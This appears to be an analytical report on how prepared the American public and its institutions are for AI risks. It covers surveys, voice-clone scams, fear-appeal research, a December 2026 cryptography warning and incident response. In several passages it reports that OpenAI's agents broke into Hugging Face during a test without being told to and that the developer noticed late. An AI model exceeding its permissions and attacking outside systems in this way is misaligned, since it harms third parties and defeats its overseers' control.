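(12,870 + 11,440 + 8,008 + 4,368) ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.56, or 56%.

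Someone answering by coin toss would score high 4% of the time and low 40% of the time, so the respondents clearly did better than chance. But many of the 61% who scored in the middle may have known very little.

High scorers were more worried about advanced AI. Among them, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This does not prove that knowledge leads to concern, because some test items covered whether AI can deceive people and resist shutdown, and people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to say it can. The institute could check for this effect by leaving those items out of the score. High scorers were not simply more pessimistic, since they were also more enthusiastic about some benefits, such as curing diseases (91% compared with 68%, for AI as good as human experts).

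Self-ratings are a poor substitute for testing what people know about AI. In the same survey, people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI tended to hold views similar to those of low scorers, and were also more open to letting technology companies help decide how AI develops. Rutgers found a similar mismatch when it asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48% overall and 49% among daily users, yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults.

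Random guessing would have produced an expected score of 50% on that test, though if respondents could say they weren't sure, 48% would be better than guessing. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers report, concluded that using AI seems to increase people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. Some of the gap may exist because confident people are quicker to start using AI.

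Most Americans know that AI can be wrong, but fewer know that a well-written prompt doesn't guarantee a true answer. In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that 74.4% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 67.6% rejected the idea that an AI with internet access never makes things up. Only 51% rejected the statement that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, while 18% agreed and 31% took neither side.

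In the same survey, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33.3% disagreed. The statement is defensible if it means that people choose the training and set the task, but it is dangerous as a prediction of what an agent will do. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. A business owner who believes the statement might give an agent full access to a database, confident that it will delete only what it is told to.

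The 41.5% figure predates the break-in by nine months, and the survey's wording may have raised it. Before answering, respondents read a description of generative AI as a "tool" that creates images, text and music. Many were probably thinking of a chatbot writing a poem rather than an agent with passwords. Repeating the question with a description of agents would show whether people learned anything from the events of 2026.

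### Relying on AI, checking it and spotting fakes

A Rutgers survey found that 72% of Americans had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. But fewer than one in ten would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45–54% didn't want AI involved at all.

This preference is sensible, but job applicants and prisoners can't make a habit of acting on it because they don't choose how others decide about them. About three-quarters of respondents wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people. Without disclosure, a rejected applicant has no reason to ask for a human review.

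Keeping a person in charge protects people only if that person checks the AI's decisions. If a manager receives 300 job applications and AI software recommends 20, the manager might read those 20 carefully and pick one, but the software has rejected the other 280 on its own. Many respondents might object to that if they knew, though 34% said they would let AI "assist" with hiring.

Nearly a third of employed adults said their job requires them to rely on AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults, 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*).

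There is less evidence on how often people check AI's answers. Eom and colleagues found that 53.3% of adults had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. These adults may have missed many other wrong answers, and someone who knows that AI makes mistakes may still paste its answer into an email unread. To measure how often people check, researchers would have to plant errors in a chatbot's answers and record who checks them.

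The evidence on fake images and text is also self-reported. Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% of respondents considered it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI made a picture, video or text. Only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could, and 53% had little or no confidence. The survey did not test their skill, which might be better or worse than they think. Low confidence may even help, because people who doubt they can recognize a fake voice have a reason to verify a strange phone call.

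Being able to recognize most cloned voices is of limited use against phone scams. Suppose that of 1,000 urgent calls in which a relative asks for money, 10 come from a criminal using a cloned voice. A listener who notices 70% of the fakes and wrongly suspects 20% of the real calls would suspect 205 calls, 7 of them fake and 198 real. Only about 3.4% of the suspected calls would be fake, and three fakes would go unnoticed. A listener who always hangs up and calls the relative's usual number would catch all ten, provided the relative answers.

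*Here's how to secure your digital life as AI security warnings rise* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios article, gives this advice and suggests that families also agree on a code word for emergencies. It lists both under "long-term planning", after passwords and backups. They arguably belong at the top, since scams and consumer fraud using fake media were the largest group in the AI Incident Database's roundup of early 2026. A pollster could easily ask how many families have a code word, which would measure preparedness better than another question about worry.

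### Why a frightening warning needs an instruction

People who want the public to take AI seriously often use frightening messages. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the communication scholar Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain when such messages work and why they sometimes fail.

In the model, a person who hears a warning first judges how serious the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they become afraid and consider whether they can do anything about it. Their answer depends on whether they believe that the recommended action works and that they can carry it out.

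People who hold both beliefs try to control the danger. Those who don't will try to control their fear instead, according to Witte (1995) in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a recent study of college students, gives examples of each. A person controlling the danger looks for information or plans to get vaccinated, while a person controlling fear avoids the subject, plays it down or rejects the message. A warning that doesn't explain how to reduce the risk can therefore backfire, according to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*.

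The warning "Criminals can now copy your daughter's voice" describes a threat but gives no way to respond to it. A parent might worry for a day, then decide it happens only to other people. Adding "so hang up and ring her usual number" gives the parent an effective response that anyone with a phone can use.

Some psychologists doubt that fear drives behaviour so directly. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, an analysis of two decades of experiments, discusses the view of Baumeister and colleagues that emotion works largely as feedback. Drivers who scare themselves by overtaking on a bend, for example, learn not to do it again. If that is right, people learn most from an incident when their own choices led to it. The founder of PocketOS could learn to keep backups with a second provider, but newspaper readers had done nothing to cause the attack on Hugging Face,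 so they had no such lesson to learn from it.

Witte's model deals mainly with health and environmental risks, where people can often protect themselves. Individuals have no comparable protection against a superintelligent AI, so they would have to believe that collective action, such as a law or a campaign, would work and that they could influence it. The model's predictions about how people respond to AI warnings are plausible but untested.

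In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that AI could kill everyone. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026) in the Fortune article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. A friend who covers the arts then asked Forlini about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini had no answer because Coxon's main call to action was for researchers at AI companies. Coxon had not proposed any legislation or named a project that someone should stop.

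Under Witte's model, many readers should have tuned out or rejected the message, because most would have seen a large threat and no way to reduce it. The 26% who told Politico's pollster that AI leaders issue such warnings as a marketing stunt may be an example, but people could also reach that conclusion by thinking about the companies' interests, and the poll can't distinguish between the two explanations. The public as a whole did not reject the message, since large majorities in September's polls were concerned about AI and wanted safety standards. But agreeing with a pollster requires no action, and Witte's model is about what people do.

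The same post may have been much more effective with its intended audience, since a researcher at an AI company can object to a project, refuse to join it or resign. Forlini judged the post as a public warning because Coxon had gone on a media tour, and agreed with critics who wanted evidence of specific wrongdoing. Such evidence would help regulators and make the claim more credible, but it still wouldn't tell an arts reporter what to do. Some people on social media did tell others to call a legislator, but Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest that few people would think of this unprompted.

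Other warnings in 2026 gave their audience more information they could use. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The letter also offered some hope, saying that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A large bank has staff who can act on this, but a small water company may not, and its managers could find the letter as discouraging as Forlini's friend found Coxon's post.

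In October, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published *Computer Security Is About to Get a Lot Worse* (Quintin and McKinney, 2026) and followed that warning with a promise of help in the same headline, "Here's What You Can Do".

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

In the first week of December, the US government and AI companies had a chance to warn the public about a technical danger that almost nobody could judge for themselves. On 2 December the National Security Agency and two other federal offices issued a statement after AI companies disclosed discoveries that affected some of the cryptography now in use, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

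On the same day, the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The two messages are compatible because replacing encryption takes years, so operators may need to start now even if the danger is distant. But a reader who saw "no immediate threat" in one headline and "immediately" in another might understandably suspect that someone was hiding something.

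The agencies did not name the affected methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes the public reaction. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles a large amount of web traffic, advised people to assume that the two main types of encryption on today's web were affected. A former NSA official urged calm and said people were reading too much into the advisories. Many people also confused the secret findings with research Anthropic had published on 30 November about the mathematics behind the new standards. Outside cryptographers did not consider that research a threat to anything in use. The price of Bitcoin fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply.

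On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI tried to settle the matter with a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies said they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years early, and were withholding their methods.

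The only advice to the general reader was that "everyone else" could help by taking the steps the NSA laid out, but a household can't follow those steps. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA wrote its guidance mainly for sensitive government systems and their contractors, and that it told operators to find and remove several encryption methods.

In Witte's terms, the companies tried to make the threat seem smaller instead of giving people something to do. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who did the same more vividly, saying "People don't need to hoard food." If households really are in little danger, reassurance is the honest message, and a long list of tasks would have suggested more danger. But that week's statements had to get engineers to hurry while keeping everyone else calm, and both groups read the same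 news.

But the warning itself created one immediate danger for households, which was scams. Skinner, in *How to Protect Yourself Online After Cloudfare’s Warning Over AI Encryption*, quoted Ali Dehghantanha of the University of Guelph, who expected criminals to call people about an "urgent security upgrade" or tell them to move their savings somewhere safe. Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Newsweek that the most important step for ordinary Americans was to keep their software up to date, because the new protection will mostly arrive in updates.

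The table matches some of the advice from Scribner and Skinner with the danger that each step reduces.

| Step | Danger it reduces |
|---|---|
| Turn on automatic updates | Weak encryption and known software flaws |
| Replace phones and routers that no longer get updates | Weak encryption and known software flaws |
| Stop emailing scans of passports and tax returns | Criminals collecting data now to decrypt later |
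| Use two-factor login or a passkey | Stolen passwords |
| Hang up and call a number you already have | Fake bank calls and cloned voices |
| Freeze your credit | Criminals borrowing in your name |

Only the first three steps deal with weak encryption. A new password is still worth having, but it can't fix flaws in the mathematics behind encryption. The instructions were useful, but Scribner's claim that AI can now "crack the codes that keep our digital lives private" went further than the companies or the government had, and further than the public evidence supported.

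Anthropic and OpenAI could have given the main advice in one sentence: install updates when they arrive, and hang up on anyone who calls about a security upgrade. They had good reason to keep technical details secret, since attackers could use them, but this advice would have revealed none.

Public readiness also depends on who gives safety instructions. In Bryson Gillette's survey, one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, as did 26% of those who scored high on its knowledge test. Those who trusted someone often chose university researchers. But in December, university cryptographers mostly stayed silent, and Soghoian thought that those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

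### How institutions coped with real incidents

Institutions need to notice an incident, contain it and tell the people it affects. The events of 2026 were an unplanned test of all three abilities.

OpenAI was slow to trace the July attack to its own models, doing so only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents, like those in Europe and California, can't help with an attack the developer hasn't noticed. If such a law gave developers three days from discovery, OpenAI could have met the deadline by reporting on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. The law would work much better if developers also had to monitor risky tests as they run.

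The response to the cryptographic weaknesses went better. The companies found the weaknesses before any known attacker, told the government privately and agreed with it on what to publish. Replacement standards already existed, because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers. NSA and its partners also pointed to a June executive order meant to speed up the switch. Cloudflare brought its own target forward from 2029 to 2027.

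The plan still had gaps. Chenkai Weng, a cryptographer at Arizona State University, told Skinner that nothing seemed to force companies to switch, and that earlier replacements of outdated encryption had taken years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, published one short statement late on 3 December that named no algorithms. Soghoian feared that panic would push organisations into rushed upgrades that take down important systems, and cited the November failure at the Federal Aviation Administration as a warning about hurried network changes.

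Public communication was the weakest part. Caputo and colleagues described the first warnings as a "chaotic rollout" that left even security experts struggling to judge the danger. Three weeks earlier, a cabinet secretary had guessed on television that superintelligence caused the November outages. In both cases, several people spoke for the government, and no one clearly had the job of explaining what officials knew.

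An emergency exercise could find such problems before a real crisis. In June, intelligence agencies told company boards in a joint statement that "It is not enough to have controls", NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reported. The agencies wanted leaders to be confident that the controls would work in a real incident, a standard that should also apply to governments.

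Organisers could base exercises on the events of 2026, since a plan that looks complete on paper might fail an exercise within an hour. In one exercise, officials would receive a secret finding in the morning, and half of it would leak at noon. Observers would time how long the agencies took to publish a consistent explanation that included an instruction for households. In another, an AI company's staff would receive the warning signs from May and July in their original order, without knowing which ones mattered, and observers would record when someone stopped the test.

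### Whether there is an agreed policy

Regulation has broad support, but its supporters can still disagree about who must do what. The December warning, for example, raised the question of who decides when the public learns that its encryption is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and this seems to have worked fairly well this time. A foreign company, or one with worse relations with the government, might handle disclosure differently.

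The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws that its own agencies find. Soghoian considers the process biased towards secrecy and thinks it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He also raised the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and had kept them secret to exploit them. He offered no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. If such a case arose, he wanted people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in the decision.

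Some evidence suggests that Americans' agreement on regulation could survive changes in each party's confidence in AI. A Rutgers survey found that the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in summer 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Despite this reversal, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. The survey used an opt-in sample, and "strict" can mean many things, but legislators from both parties would have voters' support if they began working out the details.

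### "No one is prepared" and two other views

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took the bleakest view, that no one is prepared. The best evidence is that OpenAI's specialists missed an attack by their own agents, even though they had built the models and controlled the test. If they can't keep track of today's systems, a city council or a hospital is unlikely to keep track of more capable ones.

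Pachocki's claim that "no one" is prepared goes too far if read literally. The response to the cryptographic weaknesses showed that companies and agencies could find a problem early and had a replacement ready. But this was an easy test, because cooperative researchers found the weaknesses and gave everyone time to react, which a criminal or an uncontrolled AI would not do. The claim is more convincing for systems well beyond today's, because nobody has had anything to practise on. Its weakness as a public message, like that of Coxon's, is that it doesn't tell anyone how to prepare.

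In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A resilient society limits the damage whether it comes from a criminal, a careless company or a misbehaving agent. For example, people developed post-quantum cryptography against one danger and can now use it against another. A backup with a second provider would likewise have helped PocketOS whatever caused the deletion.

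The claim that resilience is the "most neglected" defence is hard to prove without comparing what governments and companies spend on it with what they spend on other defences. Resilience also helps only if people survive the initial disaster. People who expect AI to cause harms that society can repair have good reason to invest in it. Those who fear extinction will want it too, but they can't rely on it and have to put prevention first, because nobody would be left to recover.

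A third view is that the public is already more cautious than its leaders, and that the leaders need to catch up. The Bryson Gillette survey supports the claim about public caution. 56% of adults thought companies should never develop expert-level AI, meaning AI as capable as skilled humans across a wide range of tasks, or should do so only after someone confirms people can control it and make it safe. For superhuman AI, the figure was 64%.

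This caution is useful to a government that wants to act, and it suggests that officials don't have to frighten people into supporting safety rules first. But it doesn't make up for weaknesses in other parts of preparedness. Among the 56%, 30% had never used an AI tool, and 58% rated their knowledge as basic or non-existent. They may be right to want AI under control and still be fooled by a cloned voice. Many people also seem to expect leaders to ignore their caution, since half of all adults thought companies would develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.
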